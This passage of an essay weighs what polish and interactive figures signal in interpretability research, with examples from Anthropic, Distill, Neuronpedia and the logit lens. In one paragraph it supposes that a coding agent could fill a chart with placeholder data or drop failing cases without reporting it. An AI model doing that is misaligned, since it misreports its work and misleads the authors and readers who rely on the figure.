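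Some of the design experience came from journalism. Carter and Adam Pearce, an author of Anthropic's later articles, both made interactive graphics at *The New York Times* before they worked in machine learning. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-size commercial model, and its 26 authors included Carter, Pearce and Chen. All three are also among the 27 people who wrote the two attribution-graph articles, whose list of contributions has a separate heading for the interactive interface. Another 35 people commented on a draft, and Anthropic's communications team helped present the articles to the public.

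In the Latent Space podcast episode *The Utility of Interpretability*, Emmanuel Ameisen described how the team made the 2025 figures. After gathering and checking the experimental results, the researchers drew each diagram individually, first as a whiteboard sketch and then in JavaScript. Visualization specialists on the team had built tools that let the other researchers make figures too, though Ameisen still spent "a good amount of time aligning arrows".

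One of the hosts suggested that such a publication took about a month of extra work. Ameisen didn't give a total but said the project was unusually large, with two papers and about ten case studies. Ameisen thought a later update to one case study took a few days, including the experiment and the diagram, but hadn't worked on it and wasn't sure.

Most of the work seems to be building the tools, before the first article. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tools take 500 hours to build and each article takes 20 hours to illustrate. A team that publishes ten articles averages 70 hours per article, while a researcher who publishes one spends 520.

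Polish can also help a company recruit, a benefit that a lone researcher doesn't get. At one meeting, someone asked the interpretability team who had joined at least partly because one of these papers had seemed so compelling, and everyone raised a hand. This is weak evidence about readers in general, because people who were unimpressed would not have joined, and the findings may have attracted them as much as the figures. But if a beautiful article helps recruit even one good researcher, it may be worth weeks of design work to a company.

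### What small teams could afford

Giuseppe Birardi and Gonçalo Paulo divided the work on *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* much more simply. Birardi had the idea, ran the experiments, analyzed the data, built the demos and wrote the first draft, so any time spent on a demo was time away from the experiments. Paulo helped with the methods, supervised the project and wrote the final draft. They also got advice from Ameisen and from Johnny Lin, who created Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of models. Small teams can evidently get expert feedback, at least when they build on a well-known method.

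Grants can pay for some of the work. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a free software library for training cross-layer transcoders and drawing attribution graphs. A German government ministry, Schmidt Sciences, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported the project. Such grants may help independent researchers more than funding for one polished article would, because other people can reuse the library.

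Whether design cost more than computing depended on the size of the model. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder would take about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion version. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, the training would cost roughly $630 and $11,500. A freelance designer who charged $75 an hour and worked 80 hours over two weeks would cost $6,000. On these assumptions, design would cost nearly ten times as much as computing for the smaller model and about half as much for the larger one.

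Research on commercial models costs far more. Ameisen half-jokingly put the cost of discovering that Claude plans its rhymes in the "millions". Even with a good idea and free design help, an outsider could not have done that study.

### Reusing Distill's design

Distill published its article template as open-source code, so anyone could use its typography, page layout, footnotes and citation style. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber used it for *World Models* (2018), an interactive article on their own website. Readers could try small game-playing programs in the browser and see how each one represented its surroundings. Ha later made several more interactive articles like it.

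Ha's articles show that authors could publish Distill-style articles without a journal. But Ha worked at Google Brain and was already skilled at building browser demos, so they are weak evidence of what an ordinary outsider could do. *World Models* also appeared as a conventional NeurIPS paper, which gave it academic standing that a web page alone might have lacked.

The template gives authors an attractive page but leaves them to make the figures. Oderinwale (2025) argued in *Distilling Research at Scale*, an essay for the research nonprofit Topos Institute, that each Distill article needed a visualization expert, a web developer and a subject specialist. Publishing the code did not make the articles easy enough to imitate. Oderinwale proposed building a collection of interactive explanations that authors could cite and embed in their own pages. This would work well for a standard method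 that many papers use, but a new finding usually needs a figure that doesn't exist yet.

The template also makes an article look like a journal publication even though the journal hasn't reviewed it, so authors who reuse it should state near the title whether anyone has.

Web articles also require work that conventional papers don't. Oderinwale pointed out that academic search engines tend to favor PDFs from journals, which makes research published only on the web harder to find. A permanent identifier of the kind journals give their papers requires fees, stable hosting and regular upkeep. In May 2026, Anthropic posted *Scaling Monosemanticity* on the preprint server arXiv, two years after publishing it on its own site. A plain paper therefore has some advantages, and an outsider who can produce only one format may do better to choose the PDF and link to the data.

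### A free interface, but not for Claude

In May 2025, Anthropic publicly released its library for drawing attribution graphs. Participants in its fellowship program led the project with Decode Research, the organization behind Neuronpedia. Anyone can type a prompt into Neuronpedia and get an interactive graph without installing anything. Researchers can also run the library from a notebook on Google's free graphics processors, according to its download page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*. Its developers have tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Lindsey and colleagues, researchers from five organizations who reviewed the method that August, also offered a two-part video course for beginners.

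A student's graph on Neuronpedia therefore looks much the same as one from a leading laboratory. The shared format helps outsiders, and it helps readers too, because it makes unusual results easier to compare and removes a reason to favor the better-funded group. Ameisen also thought outsiders did not need to produce the full "fancy render" that Anthropic used in its articles.

The public interface is a simplified version of the one Anthropic uses internally, and works best for inspecting graphs that someone has already labeled. Anthropic removed several of the tools its researchers use for rapid exploration, but described them so that others could rebuild them. Ameisen jokingly warned the podcast's hosts that they would get the "messier" interface instead of the neat diagrams, but said the interface had taken much more work than the diagrams.

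The tools are also tied to particular models. To make a graph, someone must already have trained a transcoder for the model, and the computing costs come from that training. Researchers can upload graphs made elsewhere, but Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* requires the model to be on the site first. Users can create an entry for a new model, but they still can't get a graph of Claude because its weights are private.

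A standard display doesn't suit every model either. In 2026, Neuronpedia added a special page for a model in which most of the weights are zero. Its neurons carry meaning when their activations are negative as well as positive. One neuron's strongest negative activations were on Python's `sorted` function, and its strongest positive ones were on the keyword `for`. A display of only the positive examples would have left out the neuron's response to `sorted`. A researcher with an equally unusual model would need Neuronpedia's help or have to write a new display.

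### The logit lens and other plain successes

Plainly presented research can still become widely used. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in August 2020 in a plain post on the forum LessWrong, *interpreting GPT: the logit lens*. The method is still one of the most common ways to look inside a language model.

For each token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, *h*, which every layer updates. After the last layer, the model normalizes this list and multiplies it by a matrix, *W*, to get a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies the same final step early. After layer *ℓ*, it calculates

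scores = *W* · norm(*h*ₗ)

where *h*ₗ is the list at that point. The result shows which token the model would choose if it skipped the remaining layers. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, a researcher could check whether "Texas" scores highly in the middle layers before "Austin" takes over.

Nostalgebraist applied the logit lens to GPT-2 and found that the middle layers often produced sensible guesses, which later layers refined. The figures were simple colored tables with one row per layer. Researchers have since used the method widely, including to study whether multilingual models rely on English internally. Researchers at Meta supplied the polish in 2024, when they built the method into an interactive tool for inspecting language models.

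The plain post also drew scrutiny, and researchers found faults in its method. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) showed that the logit lens works poorly on some models, partly because layers can store information in different ways. Training a small correction for each layer gave more reliable results.

The logit lens was unusually easy to check. It takes a few lines of code and no training, so a skeptical reader could try it on a public model in minutes and did not have to judge the post by its looks. Nostalgebraist was also already known on the forum for posts about language models, and posted where many interpretability researchers would see it. An unknown researcher whose experiment took longer to check would have found it harder to convince readers.

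The December 2022 forum report behind both sparse autoencoder studies is a second example, since it was only an interim account of the research. Its authors worked at Conjecture, an AI company, when they wrote it, so they were not outsiders. Both examples show that polish isn't necessary for influence, but each group of authors already had an audience.

We also can't tell from famous successes how much good plain work went unread. Two excellent posts would be well known whether readers had noticed half of four or 1% of 200. Many newcomers to the field apparently missed at least one plain paper, the 2018 sparse autoencoder paper by Subramanian and colleagues. Most of them had probably never heard of it, so they could hardly have rejected it for its appearance.

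Researchers could get a better estimate by drawing a random sample of old forum posts with public code, including those that hardly anyone cited. Specialists would rate the results in a uniform plain format, without seeing the authors' names. If many of the neglected posts were sound, the researchers could test whether attractive posts of similar quality had done better. AI agents that check an interpretability project's code and data, like the one Bai and colleagues built, would make such a study much cheaper than a few years ago.

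### What AI tools can now build

Coding agents can now build a working interactive figure or a whole article site in hours, from a data file and a description of what the reader should see. An independent researcher no longer needs to know JavaScript or get 50 hours of help from an editor to publish something that looks like a Distill article.

It is hard to say exactly how much time or money AI tools save in interpretability, because researchers rarely publish how long an AI-built page took or how much of it they wrote themselves. The change in the manual work behind the figures is better documented. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (August 2026), Patel, Zhang and Hu automated the grouping of features into supernodes, which Anthropic's researchers had done by hand. They gave a language model the descriptions of the features in a graph and asked it to group them.

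They tested it on 100 questions that require two steps, such as finding the state that contains a city and then that state's capital. For 97 of them, the language model made a group that matched the intermediate step. By automated measures, its groups were also as interpretable as those people made. They then used it to annotate 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia passages, and had another language model pick out the ones worth a person's attention.

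Lindsey and colleagues found that the overall picture in a graph usually became clear after one or two hours of study. At that rate, one person would need six months to a year of full-time work to study 1,000 graphs. A small team can now survey far more cases than before, which could reduce cherry-picking as well as costs. If researchers publish all 1,000 annotated graphs, readers can see how often the method fails.

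But Patel and colleagues did not show that the groups accurately described the model. The capitals task is one of the best-understood examples in the field, so a language model may do worse on graphs where nobody knows the answer. Automated interpretability scores can also be misleading. Heap and colleagues found that random models scored about as well as trained ones. A neat diagram with sensible labels used to be evidence that somebody had spent time examining the features, but now it may show only that a language model produced plausible labels.

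Text takes even less effort to produce. The personal website of Shivam Raval, who researches interpretability and visualization, includes the essay Raval (2024), *The Future of Interactive Academic Papers [Claude generated fluff]*. The essay has tidy headings, a confident tone and a list of pioneering publications. It includes Distill among those "leading the way", although the page is dated February 2024 and the journal had stopped publishing in 2021. The page also lists a 12-minute reading time, but the essay is only about 500 words long.

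Raval labeled the essay honestly, and the label is the most useful part of the page. Without it, the essay would look like a plausible article by someone with relevant expertise, and only readers who knew about Distill's hiatus would have much reason to doubt it.

Interactive figures can hide similar mistakes. A coding agent might fill a chart with placeholder data to test the layout, or drop cases that cause errors without reporting it, and the finished figure could still look and move perfectly. An author who doesn't understand the code may miss this. Independent researchers who use these tools should link each figure to its data file and compare some of the displayed values with the originals, which takes a few minutes and protects readers more than another day of visual improvements would.

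### Cheaper prose and the Science study

Writing became easier to produce before figures did, so it offers the best evidence of what may happen next. In December 2025, Kusumegi and colleagues published a study in *Science* that found a reversal in the link between complex prose and publication. They trained a detector on human-written abstracts from before 2023 and AI-written versions of them, then used it to identify when authors probably began writing with AI. They compared the number of preprints those authors posted before and after that point with the output of similar authors who hadn't started.

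Researchers who adopted AI posted about a third more papers on arXiv, and over 50% more on two servers for biology and social science. The increase was largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions (43% to 89%, depending on the server), compared with 24% to 46% for researchers with European names at institutions in English-speaking countries. The most likely explanation is that AI helped most where writing in English had been a burden. But names are a crude guide to first language, and researchers may have adopted AI just as they were becoming more productive for other reasons.

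A scientist who writes awkward English or can't draw a good diagram may still do excellent experiments. If readers used to mark such work down for its presentation, AI tools remove an unfair penalty by making polish easier. The benefit would be greatest for researchers without colleagues who could edit a draft or redesign a figure.

The reversal among AI-assisted papers supports the pessimistic view. Many papers would now mislead reviewers who still took sophisticated prose as a good sign. The study covered preprints only up to June 2024, when the tools were much weaker than they are today. Newer models may write more plainly, so the reversal may not last, but complex prose is unlikely to become a reliable sign of quality again.

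The same could happen with figures, though no comparable study has examined them. The effect may be smaller in interpretability because the field is small and many readers know the authors. It could also be larger, because making an interactive figure used to require rarer skills than writing good prose, so readers had more reason to be impressed by one.

### Does cheap polish have to be uninformative?

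Lower costs alone don't destroy a signal. In Spence's example, where education cost the two groups *y* and *y*/2, any education requirement between 1 and 2 separated them. If a new tool cut the cost of education, or of polish, to a tenth for everyone, the costs would become *y*/10 and *y*/20, and any requirement between 10 and 20 would separate the groups. Readers could still learn from polish, but they would have to expect ten times as much of it, so authors would spend as much effort as before.

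Polish stops being a signal of credibility if AI tools make it equally easy for authors who understand a mechanism and authors who don't. The tools probably push in this direction, because an author no longer has to understand a mechanism to get a clear-looking diagram of it. An author who does understand it is still better at noticing when the diagram is wrong, but readers can't see that advantage on the page.

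Some kinds of presentation should remain harder for authors with weak results. A page that lets readers run the analysis on their own prompts now takes fairly little work to build, but readers can still use it to spot an unsound claim quickly. Readers could test the logit lens the same way in 2020, even though it was presented without any design work.

AI tools that make polish easier should help some independent researchers but may hurt others. Those who had good results but could not present them well should benefit, since readers will have less reason to skip their work. But some independents taught themselves design, and may have used a beautiful article to show they were serious without an institution behind them. They could lose that way of standing out. If readers respond by relying more on famous names, as Kusumegi and colleagues fear, these researchers will be worse off even though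 their articles are just as good.
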